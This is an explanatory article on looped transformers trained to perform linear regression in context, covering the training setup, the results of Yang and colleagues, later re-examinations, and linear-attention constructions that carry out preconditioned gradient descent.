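# Looped transformers trained to run iterative regression algorithms in context

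## What is a looped transformer, and what is regression in context?

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time, and feeds the block's output back in as its next input. An ordinary transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, instead has a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Looping gives a network more steps of computation without adding parameters.

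Researchers often study these networks on a small artificial task, linear regression in the prompt. The network receives some inputs with their labels, then one more input without a label, and has to output the missing label. Its weights stay fixed, so any fitting has to happen during a single run from input to output. The classical methods for this kind of fitting repeat one simple update until the answer settles. A network that repeats one block seems well suited to such a method, and researchers study to what extent training leads it to learn one.

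### The regression prompt

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, devised the setup that later studies took over. They started from in-context learning, the ability of a language model to do a task after receiving a few examples of it in the prompt: given that *maison* goes with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, a model can continue *chien* with *dog*. Nobody could say to what extent a model learns something new when it does this, and to what extent it looks up a task from its training data. Garg and colleagues therefore dropped language and trained models from scratch on prompts made of numbers:

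$$P=(x_1,\,f(x_1),\,\ldots,\,x_n,\,f(x_n),\,x_{\text{query}})$$

Each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, $f$ is a function not given in the prompt, and the right output is $f(x_{\text{query}})$. In the linear case, $f(x)=w^\top x$ for some weight vector $w$. For example, a one-dimensional prompt might contain the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 4. Here $w=3$, so the right output is 12.

For every training prompt they drew a new $w$ and new inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions. Training then adjusted the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the squared error, averaged over prompts and over every prefix of a prompt:

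$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n}\big(M_\theta(P^i)-f(x_{i+1})\big)^2\right]$$

Here $P^i$ contains the first $i$ labelled pairs and the next input, and $x_{n+1}$ is the query. Since $w$ changes with every prompt, $\theta$ cannot store the answer itself, but it can store a method for computing a prediction from the labelled pairs.

The trained model, a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, came close to the accuracy of least squares, the best possible estimator for this problem. Its error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an expected error of 1. Memorisation does not explain these results, because Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would leave an error of around 0.2. So the network runs some procedure that works on new data, but their experiment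 does not show which one.

### The textbook solvers

Write the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as a vector $y$. Least squares picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the labelled pairs. With at least $d$ independent inputs there is a formula for it:

$$w^*=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The product $X^\top y$ measures how the labels vary with each input coordinate, and the inverse corrects for differences in the coordinates' scale and for correlations between them. Ridge regression is a variant that adds a multiple of the identity matrix inside the inverse, which keeps the weights small when the data are noisy or scarce.

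Gradient descent avoids the inverse. It starts from a guess, here $w_0=0$, and keeps moving it downhill on the squared error:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{n}X^\top(Xw_t-y)$$

The bracket holds the current errors on the labelled pairs, and the step size $\eta$ sets how strongly they change the guess. On the prompt with the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), a step size of 0.2 moves $w$ from 0 to 1.5, then to 2.25, then to 2.625. The distance to 3 halves at every step, and the prediction for the query is 6 after the first step, 9 after the second and 10.5 after the third.

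In more dimensions the distance shrinks at a different rate in each direction. Take the covariance matrix of the inputs, which for the examples in one prompt is $X^\top X/n$ (the inputs have mean zero). Along an eigenvector of it with eigenvalue $\lambda$, one step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta\lambda$. A step size that is safe in the steepest direction is too timid in the flattest, and the condition number measures how bad the mismatch is:

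$$\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$$

With $\eta=1/\lambda_{\max}$, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by only a fraction $1/\kappa$ per step. Convergence can therefore be slow even for Gaussian inputs like those of Garg and colleagues. Their distribution has $\kappa=1$, but a few dozen random inputs are spread unevenly across directions. For large problems with twice as many examples as dimensions, the examples' condition number is about 34, by a standard result in random-matrix theory (the Marchenko–Pastur law), so the error in the slowest direction takes nearly eighty steps to fall by 90%.

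Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$, so that flat directions get longer steps:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-A\cdot\frac{1}{n}X^\top(Xw_t-y)$$

If $A$ were the inverse of $X^\top X/n$, a single step from any starting point would reach the least squares solution. But the preconditioner $A$ is fixed in the network's weights while $X$ changes with every prompt, so at best $A$ can suit prompts on average.

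A fixed point of a map $f$ is a state that the map sends to itself:

$$z^*=f(z^*)$$

Gradient descent stops exactly where the gradient is zero, so the least squares solution is its fixed point. An iteration may not reach its fixed point, but it will from any starting state if its map is contractive, meaning that each application brings any two states closer together by at least some fixed factor. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) states this standard condition.

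### Inside a transformer block

A transformer holds one vector for each position in the prompt and updates all of them in every layer. For regression, a single position can hold a whole example, $e_i=(x_i,y_i)$, and the query's position has a zero in place of its label. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) uses this layout in most of its experiments, while Garg and colleagues gave inputs and labels separate positions.

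Attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each vector $e_i$ by learned matrices to get a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query vector $q_i$ (unrelated to the query input in the prompt). Position $j$ receives a weighted sum of the values, with more weight on positions whose keys match $q_j$. A feed-forward layer then applies the same small nonlinear network to the vector at each position. Both layers have a residual connection, meaning that they add their result to the existing vector. The block therefore computes an old state plus a correction, which is also the form of a gradient step.

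Standard attention puts the match scores $k_i^\top q_j$ through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Each weight therefore depends on all the scores at once, and exact analysis becomes hard. Linear attention leaves the softmax out:

$$e_j\leftarrow e_j+W_O\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j)$$

where $W_O$ is one more learned matrix. The update is now a plain sum over examples of products of the data, and so is the gradient of the squared error. Von Oswald and colleagues exploited this to write down weights with which one linear attention layer performs one gradient step. The price is that linear attention departs from the models people use in practice, and a theorem about it does not carry over to softmax attention for free.

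### Looping against stacking

Let $H_t$ stand for the whole collection of vectors after $t$ applications. A standard transformer computes $H_{t+1}=f_{\theta_t}(H_t)$, with separate weights $\theta_t$ for each layer. A looped transformer computes

$$H_{t+1}=f_\theta(H_t)$$

with one set of weights. Twelve stacked layers store twelve sets of weights; one layer looped twelve times stores one set and does the same amount of arithmetic. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, press this point for language models: training with $N$ loops costs about $N$ times the compute, so the fair rival is a larger standard model that cost as much to train.

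*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the term "looped transformer" for any transformer that runs a block with shared weights more than once. This definition covers Ouro, a language model that runs all 48 of its layers four times, and Huginn, which repeats only a four-layer core between other layers that run once. Looped transformers trained for regression are far smaller, and the block is often a single layer.

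One design choice follows from the mathematics of fixed points. A contractive block has exactly one fixed point. If the prompt enters only as the starting state, then enough loops carry every prompt to that same point, and the output no longer depends on the data. Input injection, which adds the original prompt to the state before every loop, prevents this:

$$H_{t+1}=f_\theta(H_t+P)$$

A block can also keep the data available at every loop by leaving the inputs $x_i$ unchanged in its state. The block is then no longer contractive on the whole state, though the part that holds the predictions may still converge.

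### From Universal Transformers to a programmable loop

In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues brought looping to transformers. Recurrent networks reuse the same weights as they move along a sequence, which inclines them towards iterative procedures, and Dehghani and colleagues thought that a fixed stack of distinct layers loses this inclination. Their model reuses its weights over depth, repeatedly updating the vectors at all positions in parallel with the same attention and transition function. In one version, each position could stop after a different number of steps. On a set of question-answering exercises, positions took 2.3 steps on average when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three.

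Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, observed that when a network applies the same block repeatedly, its state tends to settle, with each application changing it less. They defined the network's output as the fixed point, the state that another application would leave unchanged, and found it with a general root-finding method instead of running the loops one by one. Their models also receive the input at every application. They gave a reason to think that sharing weights reduces expressive power only a little, because any deep network has an equivalent with shared weights and the same depth if the width is allowed to grow linearly.

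*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) is the closest predecessor of the regression work, but it sets every weight by hand. The input sequence contains a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad. On each loop, the block copies the current command and its data to the scratchpad, executes the command, writes the result to memory and advances a counter to the next command. A longer program needs more loops but no extra layers. Nine layers are enough for a machine whose only instruction subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, programs for this machine can compute anything a computer can. When Giannou and colleagues let an instruction call functions such as matrix multiplication, blocks of at most thirteen layers could approximate a matrix inverse, find a leading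 eigenvector, and train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent on data in the prompt.

This shows that suitable weights exist but gives no reason to expect training to find them. Giannou and colleagues warn that their constructions have nothing in common with how real language models are made.

### The reason to loop a regression model

Two papers from 2022 motivated the study of trained models. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a fixed number of transformer layers can carry out one step of gradient descent on a linear model, so $n$ steps take $n$ times as many layers. With linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues reduced this to one layer per step. If a network's layers carry out successive steps of one algorithm, a standard transformer learns and stores the same step many times.

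Von Oswald and colleagues trained a small looped model that applies one linear attention layer twice. When they moved to five layers with separate weights, they had to fit a different step size to each layer to match the network's behaviour, which is impossible when the layers share weights.

In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) then focused on the loop itself. They pointed out that the least squares formula requires a matrix inverse, which transformers learn less easily than multiplication, while gradient descent only requires computing $X^\top(Xw-y)$ repeatedly. So they trained a looped version of Garg and colleagues' model, with a loss on its last several loops, to see whether it could match the standard model with far fewer parameters.

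The motivating argument has a gap, because shared weights do not force a network to do the same thing on every loop. The hand-built machine of Giannou and colleagues runs a different command on each loop with the same weights, because its state includes a counter. A trained block could in principle also keep track of the loop number and behave like a stack of different layers, so whether it repeats a single update has to be measured.

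### Checking an explanation against known algorithms

Regression is a good task for that measurement. Interpretability research tries to work out what computation a trained network performs, and for most tasks nobody has a list of the possible answers. For linear regression, textbooks give the solvers and their formulas, so a proposed explanation predicts specific numbers that we can compare with the network's output.

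Akyürek and colleagues gave a trained 16-layer standard transformer and a set of textbook predictors the same data, and measured the average squared difference between their predictions. They also compared the weight vectors implied by those predictions. Prompts with fewer examples than dimensions are particularly useful for these comparisons, because many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly and different methods pick different ones. On noiseless data, the transformer agreed closely with least squares, and clearly less well with ridge regression, nearest-neighbour averaging, or one step of gradient descent.

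A model's final predictions can match an algorithm's even if the model computes them differently. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports an average squared test error of 0.000058 for a trained linear-attention model. Four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size reach a comparable error, so judging by error alone, the model might be running those steps. The paper instead interprets the model as implementing the closed-form solution, and notes that a network of that size looks too simple to run four steps under a known construction.

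A looped model offers more to compare because one can read a prediction after every loop. We can add a third candidate, Newton's iteration, to the earlier example with pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and query 4. It approximates the inverse of a matrix $S$ with the update $M_{t+1}=M_t(2I-SM_t)$, which uses only multiplication and subtraction and squares the error at each step. Here $S=X^\top X/n=2.5$, and with a rough first guess of 0.2 for the inverse, its first prediction matches that of gradient descent with step size 0.2.

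| Prediction | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration | Closed form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 3rd | 10.5 | 11.25 | 12 |
| 4th | 11.25 | 11.95 | 12 |

It takes three loops to distinguish gradient descent from Newton's iteration on this prompt. After a few dozen loops, all three columns show 12 again.

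## How is a looped transformer trained on regression, and how well does it predict?

Yang and colleagues used the same Gaussian prompts, GPT-2 architecture and optimiser as Garg and colleagues, but changed the stack of layers and the training loss. Their prompts had 40 labelled examples. They presented a first version at a 2023 workshop and the full paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Other groups have since reused the training setup, and their results show that some of the original claims were too broad.

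### The block and its update

The block is a single GPT-2 layer in which every position holds a vector of 256 numbers. Its attention has 8 heads, which are separate attention computations that run in parallel, each with keys and values of 32 numbers. The attention weights fill four 256 × 256 matrices, and the feed-forward weights fill two 256 × 1,024 matrices. These total $12\cdot 256^2=786{,}432$ weights, matching the 0.79 million that Yang and colleagues give for the looped model. Their twelve-layer standard model has 9.48 million.

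A learned linear map first turns the numbers in the prompt into vectors of this width. Call the result $P$. Input injection adds it to the state before every loop, and the state starts at zero:

$$Y_0=0,\qquad Y_{t+1}=M_\theta(Y_t+P)$$

The state starts at zero, so the first loop computes $M_\theta(P)$ from the prompt alone, and the second computes $M_\theta(M_\theta(P)+P)$. Another linear map, the same for all loops, converts the state into predicted labels.

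GPT-2's attention is causal, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The prediction for $x_{i+1}$ therefore depends only on $x_{i+1}$ and the first $i$ labelled pairs. A single run makes 41 predictions, the first with no examples, where the best guess is zero, and the last with all 40. The same weights are used for every prediction, so the update the block learns must work whether there are 3 examples or 40.

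### A loss over the last T loops

Write $\hat y_t(P^i)$ for the prediction after loop $t$ when the model has the first $i$ labelled pairs and the next input. Training runs the block for $L$ loops and averages the squared error over the last $T$ of them and over all prefixes of the prompt:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=L-T+1}^{L}\ \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(\hat y_t(P^i)-f(x_{i+1})\big)^2\right]$$

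Here $k$ is the number of labelled examples. (Yang and colleagues' indexing starts the sum one loop earlier.) For linear functions they used $L=20$ and $T=15$, so the loss includes only loops 6 to 20.

The loss is averaged over a window of loops, with the true label as the target at each one. This favours a block whose predictions become accurate and stay accurate, as a convergent solver's do. A loss on loop 20 alone would not penalise useless predictions at loops 19 and 21. The loss doesn't include gradient descent steps or intermediate values of $w$, so if a block learns an optimiser's steps, it does so only because they lead to the label.

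The loss also encourages the block to converge within a set number of loops, because it penalizes predictions that are still far off at loop 6. Yang and colleagues observed that the predictions settle before loop $L$, and that they settle sooner when $L$ is smaller. The speed of convergence therefore depends partly on the training settings, which matters for anyone trying to identify the algorithm by its speed.

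The window also saves memory. Backpropagation, which computes how each weight should change, works backwards through a run and needs the stored results of every step it passes. Yang and colleagues modelled their loss on truncated backpropagation through time, an old technique for recurrent networks that goes back only a fixed number of steps. They say $T$ determines how much memory training needs and $L$ determines how long a forward run takes. The unscored early loops still improve during training because they use the same weights as the later ones.

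$L$ grows during training, which moves the window from the first $T$ loops to the last $T$ of the full $L$ loops. Yang and colleagues also kept Garg and colleagues' curriculum, which starts with low-dimensional inputs and short prompts, then increases the dimension and prompt length. They don't call the schedule for $L$ a curriculum, because a curriculum goes from easy to hard, and getting the answer right within the first $T$ loops can be harder than getting it right later. When they compared training with and without the schedule for $L$, it made little difference except on decision trees, where it helped slightly.

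They chose the number of loops $L$ and the window $T$ by search. For linear functions they tried 12, 20, 30, 40 and 50 loops with windows of 5, 10 and 15. Smaller windows gave larger errors on every task. A window of 20 made training unstable without a stabiliser such as weight decay or gradient clipping, which they left out to keep the comparison with Garg and colleagues' training fair. At $L=12$ the looped model applies as many layers as the standard model, but it was less accurate. They chose $L=20$, the smallest $L$ whose predictions also remained stable past the last training loop.

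The learning rate was 0.0001 throughout this search. *Loop-μP* (2026) reports that in looped language models the best learning rate changes with the number of loops, and that more loops make training less stable. If the same holds for small regression models, some of the differences between values of $L$ arise because the learning rate suited some values better than others.

### Accuracy on linear functions

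Yang and colleagues measured the error on 1,280 new prompts from the training distribution. The looped model did about as well as the twelve-layer standard model and nearly as well as least squares.

Without noise, and with at least 20 independent examples, least squares recovers $w$ exactly apart from rounding, but a trained network keeps some error. In *AlgoFormer*, Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a looped layer with one ordinary layer before it and one after it, using the same $L=20$ and $T=15$. On noiseless linear regression, the network's error stayed at around 0.001, while the error of Newton's iteration dropped to machine precision. An error of 0.001 is hard to tell from zero on a plot whose axis runs up to 1, but it is large if the network is supposed to be running a convergent solver, because a real solver's error would have kept falling.

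Gao, Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to finite training data and imperfect optimisation. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) adds an architectural cause: transformers with softmax attention struggle to multiply numbers precisely. The paper therefore trained models built entirely from polynomial operations, including linear attention, to perform steps of gradient descent. Applied repeatedly, these models had a mean squared error 100,000 times lower than standard transformers trained end to end. The architecture may not explain the whole difference, because these models also used a special training recipe and were trained on the steps themselves, whereas Yang and colleagues' model was trained only on labels. Still, a model applied repeatedly can evidently reach an error below 0.001.

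The looped model also learned the task from fewer distinct prompts than the standard model did. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on fixed sets of prompts, reused throughout training, and varying the size of the set. They switched off the curriculum and used 10-dimensional inputs with 20 examples per prompt. The result also held with 5 and 20 dimensions. They attribute it to the looped model's smaller number of parameters, which is plausible because a network with fewer weights can memorise less. But the looped model also differs in structure from the twelve-layer standard model. They did not test a standard model with about 0.79 million parameters spread over several narrower layers, which would help to separate the two explanations.

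### Sparse functions, trees and small networks

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other kinds of function from Garg and colleagues' paper, all with 20-dimensional inputs. A sparse linear function has only three nonzero weights. A decision tree of depth 4 checks the sign of one input coordinate at each level and outputs the number stored at the leaf it reaches. A two-layer ReLU network adds up the outputs of 100 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative values with zero. The last column of the table shows $L$ divided by 12, the number of layers in the standard model.

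| Function class | Training loops $L$ | Loss window $T$ | Layer applications, relative to the standard model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 20 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Sparse linear | 20 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Decision tree | 70 | 15 | 5.8 |
| Two-layer ReLU network | 12 | 5 | 1.0 |

On trees and ReLU networks the looped model matched the standard one, and on sparse functions it did better. (The paper's introduction also claims an advantage on trees, but its results section reports only a match there.)

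Yang and colleagues suggest that the necessary $L$ and $T$ could measure how hard a task is for a transformer. Sparse functions fit this idea, since predictions for them settle with a smaller window than for dense ones. Trees also fit, with 31 parameters to infer and 70 loops. The ReLU networks do not, since each has about 2,100 parameters but needs only 12 loops, and Yang and colleagues say that they cannot explain this. Perhaps a prompt contains too few examples to determine such a network, so only a rough fit is possible and the block reaches it quickly. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. If it is right, $L$ reflects how much the data allow the fit to be refined rather than how hard the task is.

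The result on sparse functions needs a closer look, because Yang and colleagues write that the looped model outperforms even the Lasso. The Lasso is the textbook method for sparse problems. It adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to the squared error, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. With 40 examples, the errors were:

| Method | Squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Least squares | 8.21 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
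| Lasso | 1.32 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Looped transformer | 6.12 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Standard transformer | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

The looped model's error is about a third of the standard model's but more than four times the Lasso's. Least squares beats everything, because 40 noiseless examples determine 20 weights completely and knowing that most of them are zero no longer helps. (The Lasso's penalty even does some harm at this point, by pulling the nonzero weights towards zero.)

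Yang and colleagues say that "outperforming" refers to the trend as the number of examples grows, not the precision of the final solution. The looped model has a smaller error than the Lasso with fewer than 10 examples. A preference for sparse solutions matters most in this range because so few examples leave $w$ undetermined.

Even so, the Lasso can be beaten on this task. Every training prompt had exactly three nonzero weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and a network can learn that pattern. The Lasso only favors small weights in general, and Yang and colleagues used one penalty strength throughout, 0.01, the best of five candidates. A penalty tuned separately for each number of examples would probably have done better.

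The comparison with the standard transformer is more informative because both networks trained on the same kind of prompt. Yang and colleagues varied the number of nonzero weights from 1 to 12, with $L=30$ and $T=15$. The looped model did at least as well as the standard one at every sparsity level, and its advantage was clearest when there were few examples. They conjecture that looping biases a network towards simpler solutions, which here are sparser ones.

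The experiments also included real data from ten public OpenML datasets with yes-or-no labels. Each model trained on nine datasets and then classified items from the tenth, given labelled examples from it. The looped model was clearly ahead on some datasets (0.757 against 0.668 on one about wind) and level or slightly behind on others. But on about half of the datasets both models scored close to 0.5 or below it, no better than coin-flipping, so the experiment is weak evidence about which of them is the better learner.

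### Layers, width and heads

Yang and colleagues varied the number of layers in the block while training with $L=30$ and $T=15$. With more layers, the predictions settled after fewer loops but reached a similar final error. Extra layers thus seem to substitute for extra loops.

Widening the vector at each position improved convergence up to 256 numbers, after which the benefit levelled off. Error fell when the number of attention heads increased from 2 to 8, but rose again at 32. GPT-2 divides the vector's width among its heads, so with a width of 256, 8 heads get 32 numbers each and 32 heads get only 8. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the number of heads and their size.

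A more specific reason may be that the inputs have 20 dimensions, so a head with 32 numbers can compare two whole inputs, while a head with 8 can compare only a projection of them. Gao, Zheng and colleagues saw a similar reversal in *AlgoFormer*, where more heads generally helped but 16 heads, at 16 numbers each, could do worse. They suspect that bigger models are harder to train. Repeating the experiment with 5-dimensional inputs could distinguish the two explanations, because 32 heads should do no harm there if the problem is the size of a head relative to the input.

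### Fewer parameters, more computation

Yang and colleagues report in their abstract that a looped transformer with less than 10% of a standard transformer's parameters performs comparably. The looped model needs less storage but more computation. A prediction on linear functions takes 20 layer applications instead of 12, about two thirds more computation, and a prediction on decision trees takes almost six times as much as with the standard model. In another comparison, a one-layer looped model needed roughly 20 loops to match the accuracy of a standard model with eight layers.

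Looping also saves little storage, since the missing 8.7 million parameters would take up only about 35 megabytes. At this scale, the reasons to want a looped model are that it needs fewer distinct training prompts and leaves a researcher with one set of weights to explain instead of twelve. *Loop the Loopies!* accurately says that looped transformers learn data-fitting algorithms with "substantially fewer unique parameters".

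Sharing weights can reduce prediction error when the number of parameters is limited. *Statistical Gains from Looped Estimation under Parameter Budgets* (2026) tests this on ordinary regression, where a network trains on one dataset and there is no prompt. Among networks with at most 128 parameters, a looped network that ran its block 16 times had the lowest average error on all three families of test functions. On a family defined by a smooth recurrence, its error was 70% below that of a network with separate weights for each layer, though that figure is quite uncertain. The advantage was less reliable on Friedman1, a standard benchmark function, where a network without loops had lower error at some other parameter limits. None of these comparisons controls for the amount of computation.

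### Later tests of the comparison

Whether Yang and colleagues' looped model matches the standard model depends on the number of loops. *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (2024) repeats the decision-tree task with only 12 loops, which makes the looped model as deep as the 12-layer standard model. At this depth, the looped model had a higher error, 0.014 compared with 0.0086. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' own search, which tried 12 loops for trees and settled on 70.

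The same paper then gives the block information about which loop it is in, using a small extra network that converts the loop number into scaling factors for the block's attention and feed-forward outputs and for its normalisation. With this addition, the model reached an error of 0.0017 with 12 loops, a fifth of the standard model's. A theorem in the paper about a feed-forward layer that has to produce a list of target values, one per loop, may explain the improvement. If the weights are identical on every loop, the paper's construction hits each target only to within the largest jump between neighbouring targets, but adding a separate scaling for each loop lets it hit them all exactly.

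The extra network adds only about half a block's worth of parameters. The larger drawback is that the model becomes harder to interpret, because the block no longer applies the same update on every loop. The model does better when it is given the loop number, which is some evidence that, at least for trees, repeating a single update is not the best use of 12 steps.

In one task from *AlgoFormer*, the labels are linear in the outputs of a small network that is the same for every prompt, so a good method first transforms the inputs and then solves a regression. A plain looped layer has to use the same weights for both steps. Gao, Zheng and colleagues' version, which has separate first and last layers, had lower errors than both the plain looped model and the twelve-layer standard model on this task and two others. On one of those two, imitating a six-layer network one layer at a time, the plain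 looped model had much higher errors than both other models. A single repeated layer matches a standard model on Yang and colleagues' tasks, but not on problems with distinct stages.

The looped model's advantage on sparse functions may also come partly from its training loss. Yang and colleagues trained their looped model with a loss covering 15 successive loops, but their standard model followed Garg and colleagues' recipe, which applies the loss only to the final output. *Inside the Loop* (2026) shows that the loss can affect such a comparison on a different task, following a chain of links through a permutation. Under identical training, the looped models solved the task and standard models with eight times as many parameters failed. But the standard models also succeeded when they had a lower learning rate, or when the loss also covered their intermediate layers. Training a standard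 model with a loss on its last several layers would test whether the same is true for sparse functions.

Researchers have reused some parts of the recipe on other tasks more readily than others. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) and *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) both add the prompt at every loop, but the latter drops the loss window and scores the output at one chosen loop. Input injection has worked less well in language models. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a training loss of 1.90 to 1.91 with injection and 1.78 without. Those models concatenated the original embedding with the state and projected the result back to the normal width, whereas Yang and colleagues add the two. They were also trained on language modelling for a fixed budget, without the aim of learning a solver.

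## How can one repeated attention block carry out the steps of an optimizer?

Yang and colleagues trained their block only on labels, so nothing in the training forced it to run a solver. With linear attention, one can show that a block could run one by writing down the weights. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, extended the one-layer gradient step of von Oswald and colleagues to stacks of layers that each take a preconditioned step. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, then used the same weights on every pass, so their looped transformer takes one step per loop.

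### The prompt matrix and the weights

These papers write each input as a column, so $X$ now has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and the covariance matrix of the examples is $S=XX^\top/n$. The prompt becomes

$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}x_1&\cdots&x_n&x_q\\ y_1&\cdots&y_n&0\end{bmatrix}$$

Each column is one position, and the bottom row is the label row. One pass of linear attention computes

$$Z_{t+1}=Z_t-\frac1n\,P\,Z_tM\,(Z_t^\top Q\,Z_t)$$

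The matrix $Q$ combines the key and query matrices, so $Z_t^\top QZ_t$ contains the match score for every pair of positions. $P$ combines the value and output matrices. The mask $M$ is the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, and it stops the query's position from sending anything to the others. The construction then consists of one choice:

$$Q=\begin{bmatrix}A&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

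With this $Q$, the match score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top Ax_j$, which depends only on the inputs. With this $P$, positions send only their label entries, and only the label row changes. This is the restricted attention that most of the exact results concern. (Ahn and colleagues put the minus sign inside $Q$ instead of in front of the update.)

Other weights can give the same layer, because its output depends on the weights only through the products $P$ and $Q$, and doubling $P$ while halving $Q$ leaves the output unchanged. Comparisons between a trained layer and the construction should therefore use these products, after fixing their relative scale.

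### One pass turns labels into residuals

Write $r_j$ for the label entry at position $j$. The pass changes it to

$$r_j\leftarrow r_j-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,(x_i^\top A\,x_j)$$

On the first pass, $r_i=y_i$. If $A$ is symmetric, the subtracted sum is therefore the prediction $w_1^\top x_j$, where $w_1=\frac1n AXy$ is one preconditioned gradient step from $w_0=0$. Each labelled position now contains the residual $y_j-w_1^\top x_j$. The query's entry started at zero, so it is now $-w_1^\top x_q$, and flipping its sign gives the prediction.

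The state does not contain the vector $w_1$. Von Oswald and colleagues explain that a layer doesn't need it, because the squared error depends only on the residuals. Changing $w$ by $\Delta w$ therefore has the same effect as keeping $w$ and subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each label. Attention can make this change to the labels, even though it cannot change the regression model's weights.

Now run the pass again. The inputs have not changed, so the match scores are the same, and the residuals take the place of the labels. If the label row contains $y-X^\top w_t$ before the pass, then after it the row contains $y-X^\top w_{t+1}$, where

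$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac1n AX\,(y-X^\top w_t)$$

This is preconditioned gradient descent, and by induction it holds for any number of loops. In the noiseless case $y=X^\top w^*$, and subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives the error recursion:

$$w_{t+1}-w^*=\left(I-\frac1n AXX^\top\right)(w_t-w^*)$$

Each loop multiplies the error by the same matrix. After $t$ loops, the remaining error is the $t$-th power of that matrix applied to the initial error, so the matrix's eigenvalues determine how fast the block converges. If any eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, the error grows along the corresponding eigenvector.

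### A two-point example

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2) with labels 1 and 2, the query is (1, 1), and $A=0.5I$. The true weights are (1, 1), so the right answer is 2. The query's match score is 0.5 with the first example and 1 with the second. The first pass subtracts $\frac12(1\cdot0.5+2\cdot1)=1.25$ from the query's entry.

| Loops | Residual at (1, 0) | Residual at (0, 2) | Query's entry | Prediction |
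| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 0 | −1.4375 | 1.4375 |
| 3 | 0.4219 | 0 | −1.5781 | 1.578 |

Here $S$ has eigenvalues 0.5 and 2, so the error matrix is diagonal with entries 0.75 and 0. The first loop removes all the error in the second coordinate. In the first coordinate, each loop multiplies the error by 0.75, so the prediction slowly approaches 2.

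The mask matters more in a looped model than in a single layer. On the first pass the query's label entry is zero, so the query would add nothing to the attention output even without the mask. Von Oswald and colleagues note that one can drop the mask when the initial weights are zero. From the second pass on, the query's entry is $0-w_t^\top x_q$, the residual of an example whose label is zero, so without the mask the block would fit that false example along with the real ones. In the illustration, its prediction would still start at 1.25 but then settle at 0.89.

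Unlike Yang and colleagues' model, the construction has no input injection, meaning it doesn't add the prompt back before every loop. It keeps the inputs in the state and overwrites the labels with residuals, so input injection would add the original labels to the residuals and make the later steps wrong. A block trained with input injection can still run gradient descent, since it has 256 numbers at each position and could store labels and predictions separately, but its weights would differ from the construction's.

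### One step size for every prompt

With $A=\eta I$, each loop is a plain gradient step, which multiplies the error along an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If the eigenvalues lie between $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$, the best single step size is $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, and the slowest directions keep a fraction $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ of their error per loop, where $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$. For large $\kappa$ this fraction is about $1-2/\kappa$, so the number of loops needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $\kappa$. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee that a looped transformer brings the error down to $\epsilon$ in order $\kappa\ln(1/\epsilon)$ loops.

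In their result, $\kappa$ covers the whole range of eigenvalues across the prompts the block may receive, which can be much wider than the range within any one prompt. Suppose that every prompt has $S=sI$, with $s$ anywhere from 1 to 100. Each prompt is perfectly conditioned, and an optimizer with a step size set separately for each prompt would finish in one step. But the block has to use the same $A$ for all of them, so it behaves as if $\kappa$ were 100.

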